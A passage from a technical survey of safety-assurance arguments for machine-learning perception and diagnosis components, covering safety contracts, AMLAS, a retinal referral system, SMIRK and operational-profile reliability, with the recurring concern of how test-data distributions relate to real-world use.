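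A 2020 paper that Gauerhof also reprints takes the same approach to pedestrian crossings. Its ODD is British roads in daylight, and one of its data requirements is a comparable number of samples for each relevant class and feature. The data come from JAAD, a public collection of driving videos recorded in North America, Germany and Ukraine by day and by night. A safety case based on these videos would need an argument that foreign crossings and pedestrians resemble British ones, and knowledge of how often each feature occurs in Britain.

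### From a contract to a probability

Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, set out the contract in logical notation. Let I be the set of possible inputs, M(i) the model's output for an input i, and T(i) the correct output. A perfect model satisfies

∀i ∈ I. M(i) = T(i)

This demands more than safety requires, so the contract restricts both the inputs and the properties that matter:

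∀i ∈ I. A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

For every input that satisfies the assumptions A, the output must satisfy the guarantees G. In the invented case, A(i) could mean that image i shows a dry city street, by day or at night, and G(i, M(i)) could mean that the detector finds the pedestrian in that image.

A model that fulfilled this formula would never fail on a permitted input, so the frequencies of those inputs would be irrelevant. The draft that Burton and colleagues submitted uses the negated formula as a testing goal, which is to find an input that satisfies A but violates G. One such image refutes the contract, and every real detector fails on many of them.

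The next formula therefore asks only for a high conditional probability, written ρ, that the guarantees hold when the assumptions do:

∀i ∈ I. ρ(G(i, M(i)) | A(i)) > ContractPerformance

A probability of success requires a distribution over the inputs, and the formula does not specify one. Suppose that ContractPerformance is 98%. The invented detector succeeds with a probability of 98.1% on the pedestrians in the test set, which fulfils the contract. The probability falls to 95.4% on the pedestrians it meets on the road, which breaks the contract even though every image in both cases satisfies A.

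The missing distribution cannot simply be added to A. A(i) is a condition on a single input, whereas a daytime share of 90% is a property of the whole stream of inputs, so no individual image can satisfy or violate it. The operational profile was one of the contract's assumptions in the 2017 argument, but it cannot be one in the 2019 formula. An author would have to state it separately, for example by naming the distribution for which ρ holds.

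The last formula links the contract to evidence. A function E takes a set of samples S and returns a measurement, such as the proportion of tests passed. Write t for the measurement target and c for the required contract performance. The formula asserts that some set S of permitted samples exists for which

E(S) > t ⇒ ρ(G(i, M(i)) | A(i)) > c

If the measurement on S exceeds the target, the model meets the contract over the whole permitted input space. Testers would look for the smallest set S for which this holds.

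Read literally, the formula is too easy to satisfy. If S contains only one permitted image, and the detector misses the pedestrian in it, the proportion of tests passed is zero. The condition before the arrow is then false, so the implication is true however bad the detector is. Burton and colleagues say that they do not intend a mathematically complete model, and the formula is more sensibly read as requiring the implication to hold for the test set actually in use. The implication fails for the invented detector, which exceeds a 98% target in testing but falls short of it on the road.

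Since the choice of E is open, E could return the lower of two pass rates, one for daytime pedestrians and one for those at night. If that figure exceeds 98%, the overall pass rate exceeds 98% for any mix of day and night, so the argument doesn't need traffic counts. The invented detector would fail this test because its lower pass rate is 90%. The method takes more engineering effort, because the detector must be good enough in the worst condition, and it still assumes that night-time pedestrians on the road resemble those in the test. Burton and colleagues allow for indirect measurements and combinations of several, but do not discuss this combination.

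### Six places that need a confidence argument

The accompanying GSN pattern, which draws on one for medical diagnosis, has a top claim that the model achieves the required performance in a defined operating environment. It contains six assurance claim points (ACPs):

- ACP1: the assumptions about the ODD, and about the interfaces to other components, are valid.
- ACP2: the performance requirements in the contract are sufficient for the safety of the whole system.
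- ACP3: the training process and the choice of model lead to a function that meets its requirements.
- ACP4: the training data are sufficient for such a model.
- ACP5: the test data are sufficient to support the performance claim.
- ACP6: the results from the test data are sufficient to support the performance claim.

Burton and colleagues assign ACP1 and ACP2 to the argument for the whole system, and the other four to the argument for the machine-learning component. They develop two claims each for ACP5 and ACP6. Under ACP5, the test set must be able to detect faults that would violate the requirements and must be representative of the input domain. Under ACP6, the measurement target must demonstrably correlate with contract performance, and the results must extend to the whole input domain, even where the causes of failure are unknown.

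This division of labour makes sense because a team that trains a detector may know little about where the car will drive. But it can leave nobody responsible for comparing the test data with road conditions. The system team could argue correctly under ACP1 that the car will drive only on dry city streets, by day and at night, and the detector team could argue correctly under ACP5 that its test set covers all of those conditions. The system team's traffic counts may still show a daytime share of 60% while the detector team's test statistics show 90%, even though both teams have done their jobs. The pattern would expose the mismatch if the system team stated the daytime share as an assumption under ACP1 and the detector team used the same figure to judge representativeness under ACP5.

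The pattern is still clearly better than an arrow straight from a test report to a claim, because it gives the premise a place in the safety argument and requires supporting reasoning there. A later argument for traffic-sign recognition also attaches degrees of belief to the contract's assumptions.

### Hiding the legs of pedestrians

Burton and colleagues tried out the two claims under ACP5 on pedestrians partly hidden by, for example, street furniture or a baby stroller. They looked inside the detector instead of taking a usual approach, which would be to include such people in the test set and count how many the detector finds.

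They trained SqueezeNet, a small neural network for images, on CityPersons, a set of street images with labelled pedestrians. The network contains many feature maps, which are grids of values that show where in an image a learned pattern occurs. Using a visualisation method, they searched for maps that responded to the lower part of the body. They then covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian and measured the maps again on the 383 images of the Munich test set. They counted a map as active if its average value in the lower part of a pedestrian's box was higher than its average over the whole image.

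Ten maps were active in 80% to 85% of cases with the legs visible, and in 5% to 25% with the legs covered. The average fell from about 82% to 19%, and the largest drop was from 84.6% to 5%.

The size of the drop partly reflects the experiment's design. The researchers selected the maps because they responded to lower bodies, and the mask covers the region where they measured that response. The figures also describe the feature maps rather than the detections, so they do not show how many pedestrians the network would miss if their legs were hidden. The result does show that some of the network's internal features depend strongly on visible legs, which a table of correct and incorrect detections would not reveal.

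That finding matters for a test set's power to reveal faults. Suppose a detector misses half of all pedestrians whose legs are hidden. If they make up 2% of the test set, the fault accounts for only one percentage point of the overall miss rate and could easily go unnoticed. On a street lined with parked cars, where perhaps 20% of pedestrians have hidden legs, it accounts for ten percentage points. Masking experiments can therefore help a team decide what to count on the road, but the team still has to do the counting, because the Munich images all come from the existing data set and don't show how often legs are hidden where the car will drive.

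Burton and colleagues give their own assessment of test sets as evidence, under four headings that correspond to the claims for ACP5 and ACP6:

| Claim | Weakness of test data |
|---|---|
| The test can discover faults | An overall result may not reveal a systematic fault, such as undue reliance on the lower body |
| The measurement is relevant | The target environment may differ from the one in which the team collected its data |
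| The sample is representative | The test data probably have biases similar to those of the training data, and may lack rare critical cases |
| The results extend to other inputs | The size and distribution of the data set limit the performance that anyone can claim |

The shared bias is especially troublesome for the distributional premise. If a team collects images on summer drives and divides them at random into training and test sets, the two sets will match closely, so comparing them won't reveal the bias, and the detector will probably do well on the test. Only data from outside the collection, such as winter images or an independent traffic count, can expose the bias.

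Burton and colleagues also assess a formal method, which has the same problem. It searches exhaustively for small disturbances that would change a network's output. Its results are sound within a bounded region around each starting image, but depend heavily on which images the analysts choose. Burton and colleagues conclude that existing evaluation methods provide evidence of only limited value for a safety case, and recommend combining several of them.

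### Listening for a dry road

Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*, applied the approach to a much simpler component, which the research institute Fraunhofer IKS assessed with the carmaker Porsche. Microphones in the wheel housings record tyre noise, from which a classifier detects whether the road is dry, and the car adjusts its chassis control accordingly. Reporting a dry road when there is water or other material between the tyre and the surface is dangerous, whereas the opposite error only makes the car more cautious.

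Camera images can differ in more ways than anyone can list, but for tyre noise the engineers identified three main influences: the tyres, the road surface and the medium through which the sound travels. They divided these into physical properties, such as a tyre's rubber mixture, pressure and dimensions, and called the result a domain model. There were still too many combinations to test, so experts reduced the number by judging which properties mattered. For tyre dimensions, for instance, the test cases include only the smallest and largest sizes.

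The classifier is easier to examine than a neural network. It compares features of the recorded sound with a prototype, a typical pattern for a dry road, and reports "dry" only if the distance between them is small enough. Engineers can check whether the prototype is plausible. Small changes in the sound cannot cause sudden jumps in the output, so a test at one tread depth provides evidence about similar depths. If a sound resembles neither dry nor wet roads, the classifier treats it as not dry, which is the safe answer.

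The goals in the GSN argument include claims that the team understands the domain sufficiently, that the training data cover its critical conditions, and that the classifier is robust against changes in the operating environment and differences between test and deployment, such as a new vehicle configuration. To support these goals, the engineers used field data to assess whether operating conditions matched the assumptions in the domain model. If a field test produced an anomaly that the model could not explain, they refined the model. This process checked the assumptions against conditions outside the data set, whereas such a check was only proposed in the Bosch arguments for pedestrian detection.

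Claims about coverage are therefore easier to support for tyre noise than for camera images. The advantage is much smaller for claims about frequency, because the domain model consists of feasible combinations of properties and, like an ODD, does not specify how often each occurs. In an invented example, the classifier wrongly reports "dry" for 0.1% of sound samples from soaked roads and 2% from slightly damp ones. If a tenth of the non-dry test samples come from damp roads, the overall rate is 0.29%. In a region where half of the non-dry samples come from damp roads, it is 1.05%, more than three times as high. Both kinds of road are in the domain model, and both sounds may be familiar to the classifier.

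Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues acknowledge related gaps. They leave open how detailed the domain model must be and what statistical results would justify ending testing. They also found that the classifier does not generalise well to completely new road surfaces and that, in certain situations, its automatic adjustment moves the "dry" prototype towards the sound of non-dry roads. They publish no error rates and recommend that a qualified third party examine the argument.

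### Unknown distributions and equal error rates

A 2022 chapter on perception functions, from the same line of work, addresses the premise more directly by identifying the unknown data distribution of the operational domain as a major cause of insufficiencies in machine learning. A safety contract describes its permitted inputs in words, which leaves a gap between the description and the real distribution. Engineers can only approximate that distribution from samples.

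The chapter also rejects the idea that tests alone could establish the failure rate, except in trivial cases. It divides evidence into four categories: measured failure rates, evaluations of known weaknesses, measures taken during design, and measures taken in operation. The last three serve partly to justify extending the measured rates to every input that satisfies the contract's assumptions.

The measures in operation include three ways to detect that a car has left its ODD. The car can compare its position with a map, use a sensor that directly measures a condition such as rain, or run a program that recognises inputs unlike the training data. The team would need test results showing how well that program separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. All three methods look for conditions outside the permitted range, so, like other ODD monitors, they could miss a change in how often the permitted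 conditions occur.

A sample acceptance criterion in the chapter offers better protection. It requires a certain overall accuracy and that the remaining errors be "distributed equally across all scenarios". If this means equal error rates, a change in the mix of scenarios doesn't affect the overall rate, just as it doesn't affect the measurement that takes the lower of two pass rates. The wording could also mean equal numbers of errors, which would be of little use. Among the 1,000 pedestrians in the invented test set, the detector misses 9 by day and 10 at night, which are almost equal numbers but error rates of 1% and 10%.

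Even equal rates protect only against changes in the mix of scenarios that the testers have distinguished. In one example from the chapter, analysts plotted detection performance against pedestrians' size in the image and found that some of the large figures a network had detected poorly were riding bicycles. If testers don't treat cyclists as a separate scenario, they average the detector's errors on cyclists with its errors on people on foot, so the detector can meet the criterion in a test and still fail in a city with more bicycles.

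## Retinal diagnosis, AMLAS and the SMIRK braking system: premises in data requirements

Chiara Picardi and colleagues at the University of York developed an argument pattern for medical diagnostic systems, with retinal disease as their example. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues adapted the pattern for cars in 2019, and the York group later expanded it into AMLAS, a method for arguing the safety of machine-learning components. AMLAS turns much of the distributional premise into claims about data, each with its own evidence. These claims mostly concern which conditions the data cover. AMLAS leaves how often those conditions occur in use to a context node that describes the operating environment.

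### An assurance case for eye scans

DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London developed a system that decides how urgently a patient needs to see a retina specialist. It works from optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which are three-dimensional images of the retina. One neural network maps the tissues in a scan. A second network uses the map to recommend an urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) reports that 5.5% of the system's recommendations were wrong in a test on 997 patients. The two best of eight human experts, working from the same scans, were wrong in 6.7% and 6.8% of cases.

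In *Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis using Deep Learning*, Picardi and Habli (2019) set out the study's reasoning as a GSN argument. One of its two main claims is that the second network matches or exceeds expert performance. The nodes around this claim describe the data, the experts and the reference labels. Picardi and Habli also sketch a general pattern, which adds a node for the clinical setting.

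| Node | Content | What the argument presumes |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | The referral pathway at Moorfields | Future patients and procedures there resemble the past ones |
| Training data | 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients referred with symptoms of macular disease | The same symptoms will bring patients to the clinic |
| Test data | 997 patients who were not in the training data | Each referral class is about as common in use as in the test |
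| Gold standard | The final diagnosis and best referral, according to clinical records | Clinicians will keep diagnosing and prioritising by the same rules |

Picardi and Habli limit their claims to Moorfields and state that they have no evidence for other settings. This restriction is sound, but it doesn't cover changes at Moorfields itself, where the scans date from June 2012 to January 2017. No node in either diagram addresses disease prevalence or the stability of labelling practice, so the argument rests on unstated assumptions about both.

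The test set has 252 urgent, 230 semi-urgent, 266 routine and 249 observation-only cases, so each class makes up between 23% and 27%. De Fauw and colleagues intended the set to represent real clinical use, but the assurance case does not compare these shares with the clinic's caseload. The researchers excluded conditions with fewer than ten cases, scans with severe image defects, and scans they could not assign a diagnosis. Leaving out the defective scans probably does little harm, since a clinic would usually repeat them. But patients with rare conditions still come to the clinic, and the system has to give them one of its four recommendations.

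The gold standard is unusually good because it uses information that became available only after a patient's first visit. It still depends on local rules, because De Fauw and colleagues assigned each diagnosis a level of urgency according to practice at Moorfields. They note that other centres may have different triage requirements. If another hospital treats a condition as semi-urgent where Moorfields treats it as urgent, the same scan has a different correct label there, which is a concept shift. Clinical judgement also varies, and the eight experts in the study all agreed on only 63.5% of cases, even with access to all the information.

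### Why prevalence matters

Suppose a test flags 95% of the people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of those who do not (its specificity). In a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, 200 of every 1,000 patients have it and 800 do not. The test flags 190 of the 200 patients with the disease and 40 of the 800 without it, so 190 of the 230 positive results, or about 83%, are correct.

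If only 2% of patients have the disease, the test flags 19 of the 20 who have it and 49 of the 980 who do not. Now only 19 of 68 positive results are right, or about 28%. The patients with the disease look the same as before and so do the healthy ones, which makes this a label shift. In general, with prevalence π, sensitivity s and specificity c, the share of positive results that are right is

sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π))

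Lower prevalence also has a benefit, because the test wrongly clears fewer patients (1 per 1,000 instead of 10). A rise in prevalence would therefore weaken a safety case about missed disease, while a fall would weaken one about needless urgent appointments.

The retinal assurance case cites a figure that does not reflect this effect. For urgent referrals, the system has an area under the curve (AUC) of 99.21% on one type of scanner and 99.93% on another. The AUC is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen urgent patient a higher score than a randomly chosen non-urgent one. It would be the same whether 2% or 20% of patients were urgent. The AUC is therefore a good measure of how well the system separates the two groups, but it does not measure how many of its urgent referrals will be correct. A team that wanted to make a claim about that number could, with little extra work,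 add a goal about prevalence and support it with the clinic's own records.

### A scanner from another manufacturer

De Fauw and colleagues also tested their system, which they had trained on images from a Topcon scanner, on scans of 116 patients from a Heidelberg Spectralis scanner. Its error rate on these scans was 46.6%. The first network misread the unfamiliar appearance of some structures as additional layers of the retina.

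Both scanners were in routine use at the same hospital. The study covered 28 Topcon and 9 Spectralis machines, so if each had produced equally many scans, the original system's error rate across all of them would have been about

28/37 × 5.5% + 9/37 × 46.6% = 15.5%

A context node that reads "Moorfields Eye Hospital" would have been correct for both the 5.5% and the 15.5%.

The team then retrained the first network with 152 additional Spectralis scans and left the second network unchanged. The error rate on the Spectralis test set fell to 3.4%, or 4 patients out of 116. On 61 scans from the scanners of a third manufacturer, Zeiss, the original system had an error rate of 16.4%, and retraining on six scans reduced this to 9.8%.

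In the assurance case, a goal states that the first network produces "device-independent" tissue maps. Picardi and Habli support it with the training data and results from the Topcon and Spectralis scanners. This evidence is good, and the example shows that a distributional claim can be stated and supported as a goal. But the evidence covers only two types of scanner, and a reader could take "device-independent" to mean any scanner. The Zeiss result is a reason to replace that term in the goal with the names of the two types.

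### Confidence arguments for data

Picardi and Habli concluded that reviewers should question whether the data are relevant to the setting, not just whether the system exceeds a performance threshold. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, by Picardi, Paterson and colleagues (2020), presents the next version of the pattern. It replaces the comparison with experts with a claim that the model satisfies its safety requirements in a defined operating context. Context nodes refer to the operating environment, the safety requirements, the model, the development data and the test data. Each of these nodes has an assurance claim point (ACP), as does the verification evidence, which gives reviewers' questions a place in the diagram.

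A second pattern provides the confidence arguments. The author lists the properties an item should have, claims that it has each one, and supports each claim with the activities that ensured it. For data, the properties are relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. In one example, a diagnostic component has to work with scans from UK hospitals, which use four models of MRI machine. The data requirement is to collect scans from all four, and the evidence is that the training set contains them. The same check would have shown that the retinal system's first training set had no Spectralis scans, but not whether a pooled test result weighted each scanner properly.

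Another example concerns frequency more directly. Pedestrians pushing bicycles have caused failures in the past, so the training set needs enough of them, and the evidence is an analysis showing that they are not "under-represented". The example does not specify what the analysts should compare the data with. They need a count of pedestrians pushing bicycles on the road if the comparison is with real traffic, but not if it is with the minimum number from which a model can learn. In the second case, the result does not show how common such pedestrians are.

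Picardi and colleagues explain how to support the ACPs on the requirements, the model, the data and the verification evidence. Their process takes the description of the operating environment as an input, and they do not develop the confidence argument for it. However, they recommend monitoring the environment after release to check that assumptions remain valid.

### Six statements in AMLAS

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published the full method the following year in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a GSN pattern that the team fills in with its own documents. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) revised some of the patterns and worked through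 an example component that recognises traffic signs.

Six statements in the patterns bear on the distributional premise:

| Statement | Place in AMLAS | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The system safety process has identified the component's safety requirements | Assumption A1.1 | An argument in the safety case for the whole system |
| Description of the operating environment | Context C1.1 | An optional confidence argument, which the diagram omits |
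| The data requirements are sufficient | Goal | A report justifying them |
| The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Four goals | Validation results for each property |
| The test data are sufficient for the operating context | Goal G5.9, in the 2025 version | A written justification of the verification data |
| The distribution of inputs expected in operation | A log of deployment assumptions, cited as context | None for the distribution itself, only a process for handling violations |

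### Assumption A1.1 and the number of stop signs

The top goal of the scoping pattern is that the component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment. Assumption A1.1 is that these requirements are correct. It is an assumption because the requirements come from a safety analysis of the whole system, which is outside the scope of AMLAS. Hawkins and colleagues say in the guidance that the overall system's safety case should contain "a full argument and evidence" about these requirements. A1.1 is therefore unsupported only in the machine-learning part of the safety case. An away goal would point to the supporting argument, whereas an assumption node looks the same whether or not that argument exists.

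The traffic-sign example shows that A1.1 can depend on a distribution, although the connection isn't obvious. Paterson and colleagues begin with an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. To convert this into a miss probability for each sign, they need to know how many stop signs the car will encounter in that distance. They give no figures, so suppose the limit is 0.1 missed signs per 1,000 miles and the car passes 50. The detector may then miss 0.2% of them. If the manufacturer sells the same car in a region with 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles, a detector that misses 0.2% will miss 0.4 signs per 1,000 miles, which is four times the limit. The detector would still pass every test against its requirement, because the requirement was calculated from the first region's stop-sign frequency.

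The derivation also depends on how errors cluster. A camera captures many frames as a car approaches a sign, so the system has several chances to detect the sign. In a similar example in the AMLAS guidance, a pedestrian detector with 80% accuracy per frame uses the majority result over a series of frames. With five independent frames, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. But if fog hides a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably hide the same pedestrian in the next. If all five frames succeed or fail together, the accuracy remains 80%. An engineer who relaxes the requirement on a single frame because other frames can compensate is therefore assuming something about the distribution of image sequences.

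A1.1 can also fail because the original analysis overlooked a hazard. Paterson and colleagues report that this happened with an AI system that helps diagnose prostate cancer. After an earlier safety analysis with AMLAS, deployment revealed hazardous conditions that the team had not identified during design. In one, the system correctly recognised cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. The team had to revisit its hazard analysis, which is the basis for the component's requirements.

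### The environment description

The scoping pattern describes the operating environment in context node C1.1. Paterson and colleagues emphasise that this information must be complete and correct, and suggest that a confidence argument may be appropriate for each context node, but they leave these arguments out of the diagram for clarity. The 2020 pattern had an ACP on the operating environment, so readers of the newer diagram have one fewer prompt to ask whether the description is true.

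The environment of some components can change quickly. The AMLAS guidance mentions models that predict the mortality of COVID-19 patients in intensive care. These predictions are highly sensitive to a hospital's admission criteria, which vary with demand and capacity. If a full unit admits only the sickest patients, the mix of patients and their death rate change, even though the hospital, the disease and the equipment are the same. A description of the environment that gives only the hospital's name and the type of ward would not show this change.

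Hawkins and colleagues require a team that discovers an implicit assumption about the environment to record it, either in the environment description or as an additional safety requirement. They favour neither option, but the choice matters for the distributional premise "at least 90% of pedestrians appear by day". If the team added this premise to the invented detector's environment description, it would become part of a context node. As a safety requirement, it would lead to a claim that someone has to verify, perhaps with traffic counts or by restricting when the car may drive.

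### What the data requirements cover

The data-management pattern has the top goal that the data for developing and verifying the model are sufficient. Two goals support it. One is that the data requirements are sufficient to make a safe model possible, and the other is that the data satisfy these requirements. The second goal divides into four, one each for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. In the traffic-sign example, the requirements and the evidence are as follows:

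| Property | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The images are representative of those from the car's camera | The camera differs, but has comparable performance and the same resolution |
| Relevance | All signs are ones found on UK roads | The images come from Germany, and the team removes those with irrelevant signs |
| Completeness | Every viable combination of weather, lighting and sign condition is present | Heavy rain was too rare, so the team added synthetic images |
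| Accuracy | Each box around a stop sign contains the whole sign, even if something partly hides it | Training for the labellers and random checks of their work |
| Balance | Each sign in the Highway Code has the same number of samples | The team merged rare wildlife signs into one class and discarded surplus speed signs |

This is a clear improvement on a context node that reads "representative test set". A reviewer can object to a particular requirement or to its evidence, because both are in the diagram. For example, the evidence for relevance is weak, since removing German signs from German images does not produce British signs, British road markings or traffic on the left.

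A relevance requirement could cover most of the distributional premise if it is worded broadly enough and answered with evidence. When Hawkins and colleagues discuss using American hospital data for a British system, they ask the team to explain how demographics, policies and equipment differ between the two countries, and how the differences affect the validity of the data. Demographics can change how common each type of patient is, policies can change which patients reach the hospital or which label they receive, and equipment can change what their scans look like. The requirement in the traffic-sign example is narrower and compares only the cameras and the types of sign.

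Completeness concerns coverage. The traffic-sign example has four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of ambient light, three of obstruction and three of damage, which makes 1,728 combinations, some of them impossible. A data set with one image of each would be complete, but three-quarters of its images would show rain and three-quarters would show fog. Completeness therefore does not ensure realistic proportions, and a team that pursues it literally may make them less realistic.

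Accuracy concerns the labels. The AMLAS guidance cites a study by Krause and colleagues in which three retina specialists labelled the same images. When the researchers replaced the specialists' majority vote with labels they had agreed on through adjudication, the measured error rate of the same model fell by 30%. A test result therefore depends on the labelling procedure as well as the model. Staff training and random checks can establish that labellers followed a procedure, but the team also has to show that the procedure matches the definition of a correct answer in use.

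Balance is the only one of the four properties that explicitly concerns frequencies. According to the guidance, balance requirements must specify "the required distribution of samples in the data sets". An author could specify the operational distribution, and the data-validation results would then show whether the data match it. The examples, however, suggest equal numbers. In one, a model for predicting acute kidney injury was trained on data in which 93.6% of patients were men, although doctors would use it for both sexes. Suppose such a model is wrong for 5% of men and 15% of women. Its error rate would be 5.6% on a test set with 93.6% men and 10% on one with equal numbers of men and women. The 10% figure is right for a hospital that treats equal numbers of each but too high for one that treats mostly men.

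Equal numbers of examples per class help a model learn rare classes. In the traffic-sign example, however, a pooled result from a test set balanced this way would give speed limit signs no more weight than a sign that drivers may see once a year.

A team that meets all four goals can have good evidence that its data match the described environment. It still needs to show that the description matches actual use, including how often each condition occurs. The invented pedestrian detector's test set could satisfy all four goals while the detector still missed 4.6% of pedestrians on the road.

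### Test data that look for trouble

The verification pattern requires testing, formal proof or both. In the 2021 guidance, test data have to cover a sufficient range of inputs that represent the operating environment, and the team justifies their sufficiency in a log. The 2025 version has a separate goal for this, G5.9, which states that the test data are sufficient to verify the intent of the safety requirement in the operating context. G5.9 is the most natural AMLAS goal in which to state the distributional premise. If the requirement limits the miss rate on the road, sufficient test data must allow an estimate of that rate, and a reviewer can ask how the estimate is made.

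Paterson and colleagues want testers to look for difficult but realistic cases and over-represent them in the test data, which need not be balanced or complete. This advice is hard to reconcile with the data-management pattern, which applies the same data requirements to the development, internal test and verification data. A team that follows the advice should write separate requirements for its verification data, or the goal about balance will be false for that data.

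However, difficult test data can simplify the argument about frequencies. With equal numbers of daytime and night-time pedestrians, the invented detector's miss rate in testing is 5.5%. The rate on the road will be no higher as long as at most half of the pedestrians there appear at night, and the night-time pedestrians are no harder to detect than those in the test. The first condition is much easier to support than a claim that the two distributions are identical, because even a rough traffic count could settle it. Meeting the 2% limit would then require a better detector, but not precise knowledge of the traffic. The testers must still identify the difficult cases correctly. In the study of traffic signs described earlier, for example, the pipeline missed more signs by day than at night.

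The traffic-sign example depends on frequency in another way, because its main performance requirement is a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, so it changes with prevalence, as the reliability of a positive medical test does. Two of the component's safety requirements show how large this effect can be. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres, and must report a non-existent one in less than 1% of frames.

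In a test set of 10,000 frames, half of which contain a stop sign, a detector exactly at these limits makes 4,750 correct detections and 50 false ones, for a precision of 99%. On a road where one frame in 100 contains a stop sign, the same detector makes 95 correct detections and 99 false ones in 10,000 frames, for a precision of 49%. Mean average precision combines precision at many detector settings and does not fall in exactly the same way, but it also depends on the proportion of frames without signs. A threshold of 0.90 therefore has a clear meaning only for a stated frequency of stop signs. The two requirements on individual frames do not have this problem.

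The detector must also reach 0.90 across the whole range of listed weather and lighting conditions. If the team checks each condition separately, a change in the weather weakens the argument much less. Fog needs special treatment, and Paterson and colleagues describe a method that adds increasing amounts of artificial fog until the detector fails. In their illustrative graph, it fails at a level of 0.5, which they would accept if fog in normal operation stays below that level. That condition is a premise about the environment, and supporting it requires weather data for the car's intended routes and a way to convert visibility in metres into the method's artificial scale.

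### The expected distribution, recorded as an assumption

The deployment pattern in the 2021 guidance includes a goal that the system is robust against erroneous inputs and outputs. The argument supporting this goal must consider assumptions about the environment that may become invalid. In the guidance's example, a team has assured a pedestrian detector only for daylight, so the car measures the light level and hands control back to the driver if it falls too low. This works because darkness is outside the permitted conditions and a sensor can detect it.

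The 2025 version is more explicit about distributions. Teams must record assumptions about "the input distribution likely to be encountered by the model in operation" in a log of deployment assumptions. Goal G6.4, whose context node refers to this log, is the claim that a process will acceptably manage any violations of these assumptions throughout the system's life.

The premise is now written down, which is progress, but only as an assumption. G6.4 covers what the team will do if the assumption proves false and does not require evidence that it is true on the day of release. In the invented case, the log could record a daytime share of 90%, and the argument would still be complete even though the detector missed too many pedestrians until the process took effect. Paterson and colleagues describe their framework for assurance throughout a system's life as ongoing work and list the design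 of monitoring mechanisms as an open question.

SCSC's guidance on autonomous systems, SCSC-153B, makes it an objective for the component to tolerate inputs unlike its training data. An objective needs evidence, so it is stronger than an entry in an assumptions log. This objective covers unfamiliar inputs, such as the first Spectralis scans in the retinal study, but not an increase in the share of familiar night-time images.

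### SMIRK and its simulator

Markus Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system, and published a complete safety case for its machine-learning component in *Ergo, SMIRK is safe*. SMIRK is a demonstrator that runs in a simulator, with a deliberately small ODD. According to Paterson and colleagues, the project confirmed that context and safety requirements are important, especially when combined with further evaluation through simulation. It also showed how a team can return to earlier stages of AMLAS when later results make that necessary.

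SMIRK's training and test images come from the same simulator in which the system operates, so its distributional premise is easier to support than that of almost any system used on real roads. The developers decide how pedestrians look, where they walk and how often each situation occurs, and the simulator labels every image correctly. If the developers use the same settings for testing and operation, the two distributions are the same by construction.

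The support holds only within the simulator. For a real car, the team would first have to show that simulated images are close enough to camera images. Test images from the same simulator cannot show this, because they share any artificial features of the training images. Suppose that every simulated pedestrian has an unnaturally sharp outline and the detector learns to rely on it. The detector will do well on new simulated pedestrians, including those in poses and places absent from the training data, but may fail on real ones. Keeping the test images hidden from the developers, as AMLAS requires, prevents them from tuning the detector to those particular images but does not remove the shared outline.

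In the AMLAS guidance, Hawkins and colleagues guard against this by asking teams to identify the gaps between a simulation and reality and to demonstrate that these gaps do not matter for safety. They warn that simulators often represent sensor noise poorly, such as the reflections that disturb laser scanners, and they recommend testing on the actual system wherever possible. The deployment pattern includes the goal that any simulation used in the integration tests sufficiently represents the real system. To support that goal for a car, a team would need labelled real images from at least a sample of the conditions in the ODD. Similarly, no number of further Topcon scans would have revealed the retinal system's problem on the Spectralis.

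The second gap is in how often each kind of pedestrian appears. A simulator can generate equal numbers of pedestrians crossing from the left and from the right, of adults and children, or of near and distant figures, because someone chose those settings. The team therefore knows exactly which distribution its test result applies to. It could reweight the results for a particular town, but only after counting the pedestrians there.

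## Reliability computed for a stated input distribution

SMIRK's developers knew which distribution their simulator produced, but to apply a test result to a town, they would have had to count real pedestrians there. Software reliability engineers have long treated such a count as part of the evidence, because they define a program's failure probability relative to its operational profile, the distribution of inputs it meets in use. In 2021, a group based at the University of Liverpool adapted this approach to machine-learning classifiers. Their method estimates the profile from data, so a safety argument can include a claim about the profile, with evidence and a margin of error. A 2023 method removes images from an existing test set until the rest resemble what the system meets in operation.

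### Failure rates and operational profiles

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, sets out the classical calculation. Let P(x) be the probability that a system receives input x in use, and let F(x) equal 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. The probability of failure on the next input is then

Σ F(x) P(x)

summed over all possible inputs. Two people who run the same program can therefore experience different failure rates, because P differs between them.

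The number of faults in a program is a poor predictor of this probability. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures per year, whereas removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

The distribution already matters when engineers write the requirements, as the stop-sign example in AMLAS illustrated. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) bases a model's performance requirements on the joint distribution of inputs and outputs, and calls for a validated ODD to sample the data from. The surrounding system must also ensure that the model receives only the kinds of input considered during its development.

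### From cells to a failure probability

Nobody can list every possible image x and look up its probability P(x), so *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divides the input space into small cells to estimate λ, the probability of misclassification per input. A team that wants to limit missed pedestrians would apply the method only to images of pedestrians.

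The calculation has four steps.

1. **Divide the input space.** Each cell must be small enough that every input in it has the same correct label. The method relies on an observation about image datasets, that images of different classes are at least some distance 2r apart in their pixel values. A cell narrower than 2r then cannot contain images of two classes.
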